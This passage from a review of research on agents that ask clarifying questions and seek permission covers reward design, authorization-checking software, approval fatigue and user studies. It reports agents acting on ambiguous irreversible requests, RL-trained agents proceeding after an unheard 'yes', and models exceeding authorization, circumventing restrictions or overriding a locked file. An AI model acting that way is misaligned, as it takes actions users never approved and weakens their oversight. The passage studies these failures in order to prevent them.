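Bao and colleagues then used state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO) to assign credit by comparing turns from different rollouts in which the agent faced the same situation. Free-text conversations almost never match word for word, so the agent writes a short summary, hidden from the customer, before every action. The summary records what the task needs, what is still missing, and how the agent is trying to get it, including its last three tool calls and their results.

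The software reduces each summary to a *key*. On ToolWOZ, the key consists of the kind of booking, the next action required, which details the agent knows, and the result of the last tool call. It leaves out the values of those details, so an agent that knows the customer wants Friday can share a key with one that knows the customer wants Monday. Turns with the same key form a group if they come from at least three of a task's eight rollouts.

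Let rollout $i$ have $T_i$ turns and a final reward $R_i$. The discounted return at turn $t$ is

$$G_{i,t} = \gamma^{\,T_i - t} R_i$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$. The turn's *step advantage* compares this return with $\bar{G}$, the average return of its group:

$$A^{\text{step}}_{i,t} = \frac{G_{i,t} - \bar{G}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards across all rollouts of the task. The software clips the result to between −3 and 3 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Turns that belong to no group receive only the GRPO advantage.

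In an example that Bao and colleagues constructed, three rollouts reach a point where the agent has found restaurants and knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. In two rollouts, the agent asks for the day and later succeeds. In the third, it tries to book without the day, fails and runs out of turns. Half of the eight rollouts succeed, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. If the two successful rollouts end three and five turns later, their returns are 0.857 and 0.774, and the average for the group of three is 0.544.

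| What the agent does | Return | GRPO advantage | Step advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day, finishes three turns later | 0.857 | +1 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day, finishes five turns later | 0.774 | +1 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without the day and fails | 0 | −1 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The question now receives more credit than turns in the same rollout that have no group, and the premature booking is penalized more. The method also avoids penalizing an agent for bad luck: if the customer's answer got lost earlier, the agent's next turn is compared only with turns from the same difficult position. But the return still depends on everything that happens afterwards. If the first agent had asked for the day and then made an unrelated mistake, its question would also have received a negative step advantage.

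### Where the gain came from

STAGPO usually began with a cold start, in which the model imitated 33 of its own successful conversations. The next table shows the smaller model's success on ToolWOZ when 40% of sentences were lost in both training and testing.

| Method | Without the cold start | With the cold start |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with written summaries | – | 60.1% |
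| UserRL | – | 57.9% |
| InfoPO | 74.0% | – |
| STAGPO | 67.1% | 76.8% |

GRPO scored no better with written summaries than without them, so the gain came from comparing turns, not from the summaries alone. A summary can be wrong and still be useful, as long as the agent makes the same error in the same situation across rollouts. In a separate experiment, rewarding the agent for accurate summaries lowered its training reward, because accuracy was unrelated to success within a group.

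STAGPO's lead depends on the cold start, which raised its score by almost 10 points and lowered GRPO's by about as much. Bao and colleagues suggest that imitation reduces the variety of what the model tries, and that GRPO then reinforces repeated tool calls. For STAGPO, the cold start seems to make the summaries more consistent. The share of turns that belonged to a group rose from 30% to 48% during training with it, but fell from 24% to 19% without it. Qian and colleagues used a much larger cold start, with thousands of conversations written by a stronger model, and that difference may explain UserRL's low score here.

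STAGPO beats InfoPO, the best alternative, by 2.8 points, or about two of the 70 test tasks. STAGPO's score is an average of three training runs, while InfoPO's comes from one. GRPO's 72.0% is also an average of three runs, with checkpoints chosen on separate validation tasks, whereas the 62.1% in the earlier table comes from a single run. Training procedure can evidently matter as much as the choice of method. The larger model scored 81.5% with STAGPO, 77.9% with InfoPO and 77.2% with cold-started GRPO, all in single runs.

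On τ²-bench, STAGPO's lead over GRPO almost disappears. With 40% of sentences lost, the smaller model scored 40.6% with STAGPO and 39.6% with GRPO from the same cold start, a difference of less than one of the 24 test tasks. Bao and colleagues compare STAGPO's score with the 24.0% that GRPO reached without a cold start. STAGPO's reward on this benchmark also gave partial credit to failed conversations. The larger model scored 42.7% with STAGPO, one point more than with GRPO trained on a mixture of loss rates.

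STAGPO didn't lead in several tests. When the smaller model was trained and tested on ToolWOZ with full replies, InfoPO scored 85.3% and STAGPO 82.3%. When that model was trained on full replies but tested at a 40% loss rate, InfoPO scored 74.8% and STAGPO 72.9%. STAGPO also didn't reduce exact repeats of tool calls, although fewer of its conversations reached the turn limit than with cold-started GRPO.

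Bao and colleagues had to design a separate key for each benchmark. A key is fairly easy to design for restaurant booking, which always needs the same few details. Bug reports have no such list, so training a coding agent with STAGPO would first require a way to decide when two half-finished repairs are in the same situation.

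## Asking for information and asking for permission

An agent booking a restaurant table may need to ask which day the customer wants. Once it knows the day, it may still need the customer's consent before it books. The answer to an *information-seeking question* changes what the agent believes about the task, including what the user wants, while the answer to a *permission request* changes what the agent may do.

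Let $b_t$ be the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states of the task at turn $t$, and let $P_t$ be the set of actions the user has authorized. The reply to an information-seeking question can change $b_t$, while the reply to a permission request can add an action to $P_t$.

If the agent can already predict the user's reply with certainty, asking for information has no value, because the reply can't change the agent's choice. It must still ask for permission, because a customer who would agree to a refund hasn't agreed to it yet.

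*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation between information and permission into software that checks each record change before an agent makes it. Suppose a traveller sets a limit of $100 for a flight, and the fare rises from $80 to $120. The agent knows the price but has no authority to pay it until the traveller raises the limit. Conversely, a user who says "cancel my order" has authorized a cancellation, but an agent that finds two orders doesn't know which one to cancel.

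### Four questions

Many questions do both jobs.

| Question | What the agent can learn | What a favourable reply lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of these two orders?" | Which order the user means | Cancel that order, if the user has asked for a cancellation |
| "Shall I delete this branch?" | Whether the user still needs the branch | Delete that branch |
| "I will refund to the card, yes?" | Whether the card is the right destination | Make that refund |
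| A plan submitted for approval | Which steps the user would change | Carry out the steps in the plan |

An agent that asks which order the user means is only asking for information if it wants to look up a delivery date. If the user has asked it to cancel an order, the answer also completes the authorization by identifying which order the agent may cancel.

The question about the branch, a separate line of work in a code project, is mainly a request for permission, because the agent has already decided to delete it. But a user who replies "No, it has work I haven't merged" also gives the agent information. If the user had already said to delete every merged branch, the agent could check whether this one was merged and wouldn't need to ask.

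The refund question is a permission request only if the agent waits for the reply. If it issues the refund in the same step, it has only told the user what it is doing.

An agent can get approval for many actions by interrupting the user once with a plan, but the approval covers only the actions that the plan describes. "Tidy up the project" could mean reformatting a file or deleting a folder, so a user who agrees to it clearly authorizes very little. Wang and colleagues handle group approvals strictly. If a user approves bookings for two passengers, a later approval of one passenger's seat doesn't extend to the other's.

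### Instructions that rest on a mistake

A direct instruction doesn't always settle whether the agent may act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says, "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The agent finds one item in the folder, but the user has authorized the deletion of an empty folder.

Under one proposal, an agent may act only if every claim the action relies on meets one of three conditions: the agent's evidence shows that the claim is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the user can still undo the action.

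In the experiments, agents had a search tool and one irreversible action, such as cancelling a flight reservation. Sometimes two reservations matched the user's description. The search then either listed both or showed only one and reported a total of two.

| What the search returned | Runs in which 36 earlier agents acted |
|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% |
| One of two reservations, with a count of two | 54% |
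| Both reservations | 20% |

The count already showed that the request was ambiguous, yet most of the agents acted on the reservation they could see. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second reservation and never acted without asking. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no hint of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao, Zhang and their co-authors prove that if an agent's tools show the same thing whether there is one matching record or two, the agent must act before asking equally often in both cases. Training therefore cannot teach such an agent to ask more often when there are two, whatever the reward.

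In the folder task and similar ones, the user's false claim made agents more careful. The 27 agents that acted reliably when the claim was true acted despite a contradicting count in 67% of runs when the user made no claim, and in 28% when the user said the record was empty. They seem to have treated the claim as something to check.

### Why a reward for success neglects permission

τ-bench's reward doesn't measure whether the agent got the customer's consent before changing a record. If the agent makes the right change, the final database is the same whether or not the customer agreed to it.

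An outcome reward can still favour confirmation as a way to catch mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the intended change is right, $d$ the probability that confirming a wrong change leads to the right one, and $e$ the probability that the extra exchange spoils a conversation that would have succeeded. Confirming changes the success rate by

$$(1-p)\,d - p\,e$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $e = 0.01$, an agent that is right 60% of the time gains 19.4 percentage points by confirming, while one that is right 98% of the time gains 0.02 points. As training makes the agent more accurate, confirming adds less and less to its reward, although the customer's right to decide hasn't changed.

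A reward that favours shorter conversations discourages an agent from asking for confirmation. Under STAGPO's discount, for example, an agent that confirms and succeeds one turn later gets slightly less credit than one that succeeds without asking. On τ²-bench, Bao and colleagues also gave a failed conversation up to half a point, depending on the share of record changes that were correct, whether or not the customer had approved them.

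### Acting without hearing "yes"

In the same experiments, Bao and colleagues looked at cases in which the customer's "yes" was lost and the agent received only the "[inaudible]" marker. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model asked again in 74% of these cases and went ahead in 18%. After reinforcement learning on conversations with full replies, it went ahead in 78%. The researchers conclude that training taught the agent to skip confirmation, because the reward checks only the final database.

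The result shows only that the agent no longer waited to hear the answer, not that it stopped asking for consent. This makes sense under the reward, because if 95% of customers agree to the change, going ahead after an inaudible reply is right 95% of the time, and asking again uses up a turn. The marker did not appear in training, but it was also new to the untrained agent, which usually asked again. The comparison covers one model size, and Bao and colleagues don't give the number of cases.

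*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes three developers' reports of related behaviour in much larger models. OpenAI found cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running". Anthropic described rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions in order to achieve a version of the user's goal. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, reported "excessive proactiveness" and speculated that training on long tasks had caused it. That explanation would fit the argument about outcome rewards.

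Lim and Neo tested three models. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a language model play the user from there. In one scenario, every message from the user was a question such as "Why is this slow?" The user never asked for a change, so an agent that did more than read files had exceeded its instructions. Kimi K3 did this about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate. In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a locked file. A written project rule against overriding the lock stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro from doing so, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did.

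Across the three scenarios and three models, the rate of the tested behaviour ranged from 1% to 94% and depended more on the scenario than on the model. Most excesses were mild. The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score.

### Customers who refuse or change their minds

A designer could make it worthwhile for an agent to ask for confirmation by having some simulated customers refuse the proposed action. Customers in τ-bench rarely refuse, because Yao, Shinn and their co-authors wrote each customer's instruction to allow only one outcome, so a customer who wants a particular return has no reason to turn it down.

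Suppose instead that 5% of customers withdraw the request when the agent asks for confirmation, and that the database should then stay unchanged. An agent that always confirms succeeds every time, while one that never confirms succeeds 95% of the time. Confirming now raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, so this remedy works in principle.

It can fail in GRPO if the reward also penalizes the extra turn. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the agent asks for confirmation in half of the rollouts in each group.

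| Customer | Share of tasks | Reward with confirmation | Reward without it | Advantage of confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 95% | 0.99 | 1 | −1 |
| Withdraws | 5% | 0.99 | 0 | +1 |

Confirming has the higher average reward, 0.99 compared with 0.95. But GRPO gives a loss of 0.01 as much weight as the difference between success and failure, as it does with a flat penalty on questions. The average advantage of confirming is therefore −0.9, and training would push the agent to stop confirming. Without the penalty for the turn, or with a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, the update would favour confirming.

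The agent also learns from refusals to ask for consent only when the customer might refuse. If customers withdraw only from expensive returns, it will confirm those and process the rest without asking. It treats a request for permission like a request for information, which is worth making only when the answer is uncertain. But a shop that requires consent for every change wants the agent to ask even about changes that nearly everyone accepts.

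When users change their minds, the agent also has to track which earlier approvals still hold. Wang and colleagues tested this with recorded actions from their own experiments, altering the user's permissions or the facts before each action. A version of their software that reused old approvals completed 87.5% of the cases, but only 25% without an unsafe change. A version that asked for every approval again made no unsafe changes, but completed only 25% of the cases because each allowed only four answers. The full method cancels only the approvals that a change affects, and completed 91.7% of the cases safely. The cases follow fixed rules and involve no language model, so they test how well the software tracks approvals, not how a real conversation would go.

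### Penalizing unauthorized actions

A more direct remedy is to include authorization in the score. Wang and colleagues define *safe task success* as

$$r\,(1-u)$$

where $r$ is 1 if the task succeeds by the benchmark's usual test, and $u$ is 1 if the agent made any record change that broke the policy or lacked authorization. They tested three models on τ²-bench, with and without their authorization software.

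| Tasks | Model | Solved | Solved safely | Solved safely with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.0% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Retail | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.7% | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| Retail | GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5% | 59.6% | 69.3% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.7% | 78.1% | 82.5% |

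Gemini solved 36 of the 50 airline tasks, but made at least one unsafe change in 11 of those 36. An ordinary outcome reward would give all 11 full reward. Across the table's six rows, the software reduced the number of tasks with an unsafe change from 75 to 8, usually without lowering success. The table doesn't count changes made without consent separately, because unsafe changes also include those that the airline's rules forbid even if the customer agrees.

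Wang and colleagues use safe task success to evaluate agents, but a designer could also train on it. Doing so would remove the reward for succeeding without permission. Failed rollouts, however, would still score 0 whether or not the agent changed records without consent, so an agent would have less reason to ask for permission when it is more likely to fail. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, for example, an agent with a 5% chance of success loses only 0.05 on average by skipping the question, so it has no reason to ask.

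Subtracting a penalty avoids this:

$$r - \lambda u - c\,n$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $c$ the penalty for each, and $\lambda$ the penalty for acting without authorization. Skipping a required permission request now lowers the reward by $\lambda$ whether or not the task succeeds, and no matter how sure the agent is that the user would agree. If $\lambda$ is greater than $c$, asking is always better than acting without consent. The designer must not clip the total at zero, as Sun and colleagues do with their reward for considerate questions, because with $\lambda = 1$ and no penalty for questions, clipping would turn this formula back into $r(1-u)$.

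The rewards in MUA-RL, STAGPO and Sun and colleagues' method have no such penalty, so its effect on a trained agent remains a prediction.

Measuring $u$ is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol review the record changes and a person settle their disagreements, but this process would be slow in training. A simple program could instead check that the customer said yes before each change. But the agent could then learn to ask "Shall I go ahead?" without saying what it would change, and a cooperative simulated customer would probably agree.

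The check therefore has to cover what the agent told the user. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a traveller pays for a $348 flight with a nonrefundable $500 certificate and loses the remaining $152. Their software requires separate approval of that loss. When they removed this requirement but still required approval of the payment, the number of airline tasks with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18 across the three models.

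### Reversibility and severity

Asking for permission before every action would make the agent useless, so a designer has to decide which actions need it. Let $q$ be the probability that the user would object, $H$ the harm if the agent acts anyway, and $k$ the share of that harm that remains after the user tries to undo it. With an interruption cost of $c$, the agent should ask when

$$q\,k\,H > c$$

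Suppose we measure harm in units of one failed task and set $c$ to 0.01. Overwriting a temporary file might have $q = 0.1$, $k = 0.1$ and $H = 0.1$. The product $qkH$ is then 0.001, which is below $c$, so the agent should go ahead. Deleting customer records might have $q = 0.02$, $k = 0.9$ and $H = 10$. The product is then 0.18, which is above $c$, so the agent should ask, even though the user is less likely to object.

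An undo function lowers $k$ only if the user finds out what happened. Zhao, Zhang and their co-authors gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool that could restore the record. Agents that had held back now acted more often, but the tool didn't make the agents more open about what they had done. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

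Several published designs use fixed categories instead of a calculation. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which runs scientific computing jobs, agents can read logs and edit files within the user's project without asking. Riskier changes need approval, and so does every job submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. In *AgenticOS* (2026), low-risk actions that the user can reverse run automatically, while actions that are irreversible or create a real-world commitment need explicit confirmation. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists actions that should always need extra confirmation, including irreversible payments, changes to security settings, deletion of important data, and messages that materially affect other people.

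A single click on a web page can do more than the user asked for, such as adding a subscription to a purchase. The method in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) predicts each commitment a click would create and checks it against the user's instruction. It must quote the words that authorize the commitment, so it can't treat a request to buy one item as permission to share data.

Fixed categories are cruder than the formula, but they don't depend on the agent's estimate of whether the user would object. An agent that overestimates its success would probably also overestimate how often users agree with it.

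### Approval fatigue

A permission request protects the user only if the user reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are probably safe. The rejected plans show that users were willing to say no to some kinds of request. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts and give the user more to correct, although Anthropic's data can't show which difference matters.

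Anthropic tested attention more directly in a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers. It had them work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest.

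Anthropic used the study to support *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews each action in the user's place. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. The classifier blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

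The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the total to 943. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

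A classifier can judge whether an action is dangerous or fits the user's request, but it can't consent to a refund for the customer. It helps with permission requests mainly by removing routine ones, so people have fewer prompts to read.

Fatigue also matters when setting the penalty for a question in training. The usual penalty $c$ covers the time one prompt takes, but each unnecessary prompt may also make the user less likely to notice a dangerous one later. If a reward penalized every unapproved command heavily and prompts only lightly, the agent would learn to ask about everything. Training with a simulated user would not reveal the problem if that user read the fiftieth request as carefully as the first.

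## Whether trained asking works with real people

Almost every result so far comes from an agent talking to a language model that plays the user. Researchers need separate evidence to show that a trained agent also asks well when a different model plays the user, when the users are people recruited for a study, and when people use it for their own work.

The easiest test is to run the agent with simulated users it didn't train with. Sun and colleagues' agent kept most of its task score with four of these. But simulators share habits that people don't have, so this test can't show whether the agent depends on those habits.

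### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human users with simulated ones on τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks. They recruited 451 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, to play the customer and then rate the agent. Three people attempted each task, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent in the main comparison was always GPT-5.2.

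| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These rates are approximate because they come from matching word lists and text patterns. Simulators also tended to give more details at once than people did. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers per turn, while people averaged 2.6.

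If a behaviour has a rate of $M$ in a simulator and $H$ in people, its similarity score is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For short turns, GPT-4o scores only 6.7. Zhou and colleagues combined such scores with two others, which measured how closely the simulator matched people in the agent's success rate and in ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

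The agent solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate people. The researchers attribute the lower scores to those models' trouble following the task instructions. Human mistakes may also explain some of the difference, because a participant who overlooks a line of the instructions can cause the agent to fail even if it makes no mistake.

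### What this means for learning when to ask

The study didn't train any agents, so the following points about training are inferences. If customers volunteer their order numbers, the agent gets little practice at asking for them. The agent can notice a missing order number more easily than a wish the customer hasn't mentioned. If it trains with customers who say everything at once, it may learn to treat the first message as complete.

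The agent could also learn to rely on the wrong cues. If it learns to ask when the customer sounds unsure, it will ask people too few questions, because they express uncertainty half as often as GPT-4o does.

The reward doesn't correct these errors. Participants rated the number of questions and the effort of answering them, but their ratings hardly differed between conversations that τ-bench scored 1 and those it scored 0. They also considered 70.6% of the conversations scored 0 successful. They may not have known every rule the agent had to follow, but a question that led to a result the customer liked could still count against the agent in training.

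Some simulators have the opposite fault and invent details. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. In 78% of their answers, these users added details that weren't in the task, and in 9% they contradicted it. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so the agent failed every time. When given the original request, it succeeded without asking. Training on such cases would teach the agent not to ask a sensible question.

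Instructing a simulator to act more like a person doesn't necessarily make it more realistic overall. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more realistic, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds.

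### Studies with recruited participants

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* is the most direct test of whether questions learned in simulation help people. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to ask about details missing from a request for an image. The simulated user had the full description, and the reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final version.

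They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, who each completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. In each round, the participant looked at a target picture, wrote a request for it, and answered up to 15 questions.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
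| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the target picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, but people still finished sooner and got a closer match. A model computed the similarity scores by comparing images, so the scores don't measure whether people were more satisfied.

This is good evidence that the assistant learned what to ask, but not that it learned when to ask, because it asked a question at every turn and the participant decided when to stop. In simulated tests where the assistant made that decision, it usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details than when it had to ask one question per detail.

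The study also exposed a weakness in how the researchers simulated impatience. Their impatient simulated user stopped answering after a random number of questions, however good the questions were. Training an assistant with this user didn't help, even when the assistant later faced other impatient simulated users. Real participants, by contrast, stopped earlier with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough.

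In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier study with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. During training, they scored each possible reply by simulating the next few turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The reward combined task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

Participants wrote a document with the trained model, the original Llama-3.1-8B, or the original model with a prompt that encouraged questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original and 15.6% less than with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. The trained model sometimes did this too, and one participant complained of having to repeat information.

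Participants had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether they would have preferred fewer questions. In a separate test without people, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions but also on about 28% of clear ones.

Neither study involved an agent with tools. Qian and colleagues tested their tool-using *UserRL* agents with people, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes that test as preliminary, with only five participants.

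### Learning from expert conversations

Training on records of real conversations avoids using a simulator. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called Learn-to-Ask to train on 2,000 conversations in which pharmacists asked customers about their symptoms.

The method cuts a conversation off at some turn and has a language model list the important facts that the pharmacist learned in the rest of it. If a customer mentions a cough and the pharmacist later finds out about a fever, the fever goes on the list. The agent sees only the conversation up to the cut. It writes a question and decides whether to continue or stop. The correct decision is to continue if the list contains anything and otherwise to stop.

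The main part of the reward is

$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a)$$

$R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_a$ is 1 for a question that precisely targets a fact on the list, 0.5 for one that is relevant but imprecise, and 0 for an irrelevant one. With $\beta = 1$, a precise question about the fever earns 2, an irrelevant question earns 1, and stopping too early earns 0. Once the list is empty, stopping earns 1 and continuing earns 0, even if the next question is good.

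Wei and colleagues used GRPO to compare several possible messages at the same point in a conversation. Nobody has to answer the new questions because the recorded conversation already supplies the reward. These are the results for their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Precise questions when facts were missing | Stopped when none were missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 16% |
| Imitating the pharmacist's next message | 8% | 74% |
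| Learn-to-Ask | 41% | 93% |
| Learn-to-Ask, no reward for stopping correctly | 34% | 2% |
| Learn-to-Ask, no reward for good questions | 19% | 87% |

Without a reward for stopping, the model almost never stopped. The full reward corrected this, and the model still continued 94% of the time when facts were missing, down from 98%.

The agent also earns nothing extra for a useful question that the pharmacists never asked, and they usually finished their questions in three to five turns. Wei and colleagues left very general facts off the list, such as whether the customer is pregnant, so that the agent wouldn't ask about them every time. This keeps the agent from earning reward too easily, but pregnancy can determine which medicines are safe. The researchers suggest that future rewards could penalize an agent for skipping essential safety questions.

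*Grounded in Reality* reports deploying a larger model, trained on over 100 times as much data, in an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of users a day. In a four-week test, the model collected complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions were good. The share of conversations that led to a purchase was 1.87 times that of a service staffed by people. However, that comparison uses historical data, not the test's control group, and a purchase doesn't show that the questions were necessary or the medicine was right. A later version of the paper's abstract claims instead that the agent did better than an internal expert baseline when professionals reviewed its work.

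This evidence comes from daily use, but the agent only talks, so it never has to choose between asking the customer and looking something up. A coding agent would also need a reward for recognizing which missing facts it can find in the files.

### How often coding agents ask

Coding agents do have that choice, and two sets of usage data show how often they ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but less often than it stopped to ask.

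More experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. They also more often let the agent work without approving each action. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, although they may also have brought harder tasks.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a different balance between questions and interruptions in almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, which open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The developers were early adopters, and the two studies may classify questions differently, so neither set of rates applies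 to all users.

### What usage data can't show

Only some corrections point to a missed question, so these figures don't establish that agents should ask more. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. But when a user reports that the tests still fail, the agent may have made a programming mistake that no question would have prevented.

Comparing sessions with and without questions is also misleading, because agents ask more when a task is hard. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and a question raises success from 40% to 55% on hard tasks and from 90% to 92% on easy ones. If the agent asks on 60% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, it succeeds in about 60% of the sessions with a question and 75% of those without, so asking looks harmful even though it helps on both kinds of task. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked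 7.5% of the time on information tasks that they also failed with the original request, compared with 2.9% on the other information tasks.

The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor measure of their value. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines the records of one project to speed up low-level computing code. Claude Code asked the developer 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. Many of these questions may have been about whether to finish rather than about missing facts.

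To find the right rate of asking, a developer could run an experiment on low-risk tasks. Whenever the agent is about to ask a question, the software would randomly either send it or tell the agent to use its best guess. Comparing the two groups on results, time spent and later corrections would show which questions were worth asking. The experiment would also have to add questions at points where the agent would normally stay silent, since withholding questions can't reveal the ones the agent failed to ask.

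### Delay, attention and absence

Sun and colleagues' effort grades don't count the time until the user sees the question. Suppose an answer takes ten seconds to type, but there is a 20% chance that the user has left for an hour. The average delay is then about 12 minutes, even though the question counts as low-effort.

Delays in the user's reply matter most on long tasks. According to Anthropic, a typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still nearby, but in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A simulated user replies immediately however long the turn lasts. Recruited participants are also a poor way to test what happens when users are away, because researchers pay them to stay until the task is done.

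Answering questions may also make people trust the result too much. In a controlled experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions agreed with 66% of faulty responses, compared with 57% for people who hadn't. They also reported the error less often, in 30% of cases compared with 38%. With 180 responses in each group, chance could account for some of the difference. This possible overtrust is related to people's habit of approving most permission prompts, but it occurs after the work is done, and a reward based on the effort of answering doesn't account for it.

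In Li and colleagues' tests on writing new software, agents did better when they asked all their questions before coding, even though the simulated client was always available. A real client may leave, which gives the agent another reason to ask early.

Early questions can't cover missing information that the agent notices only while working. When this happens, it could send a question and continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, as the newer question tool in Codex allows. To practise this in training, the agent would need simulated users who sometimes reply 20 steps later, or not at all.
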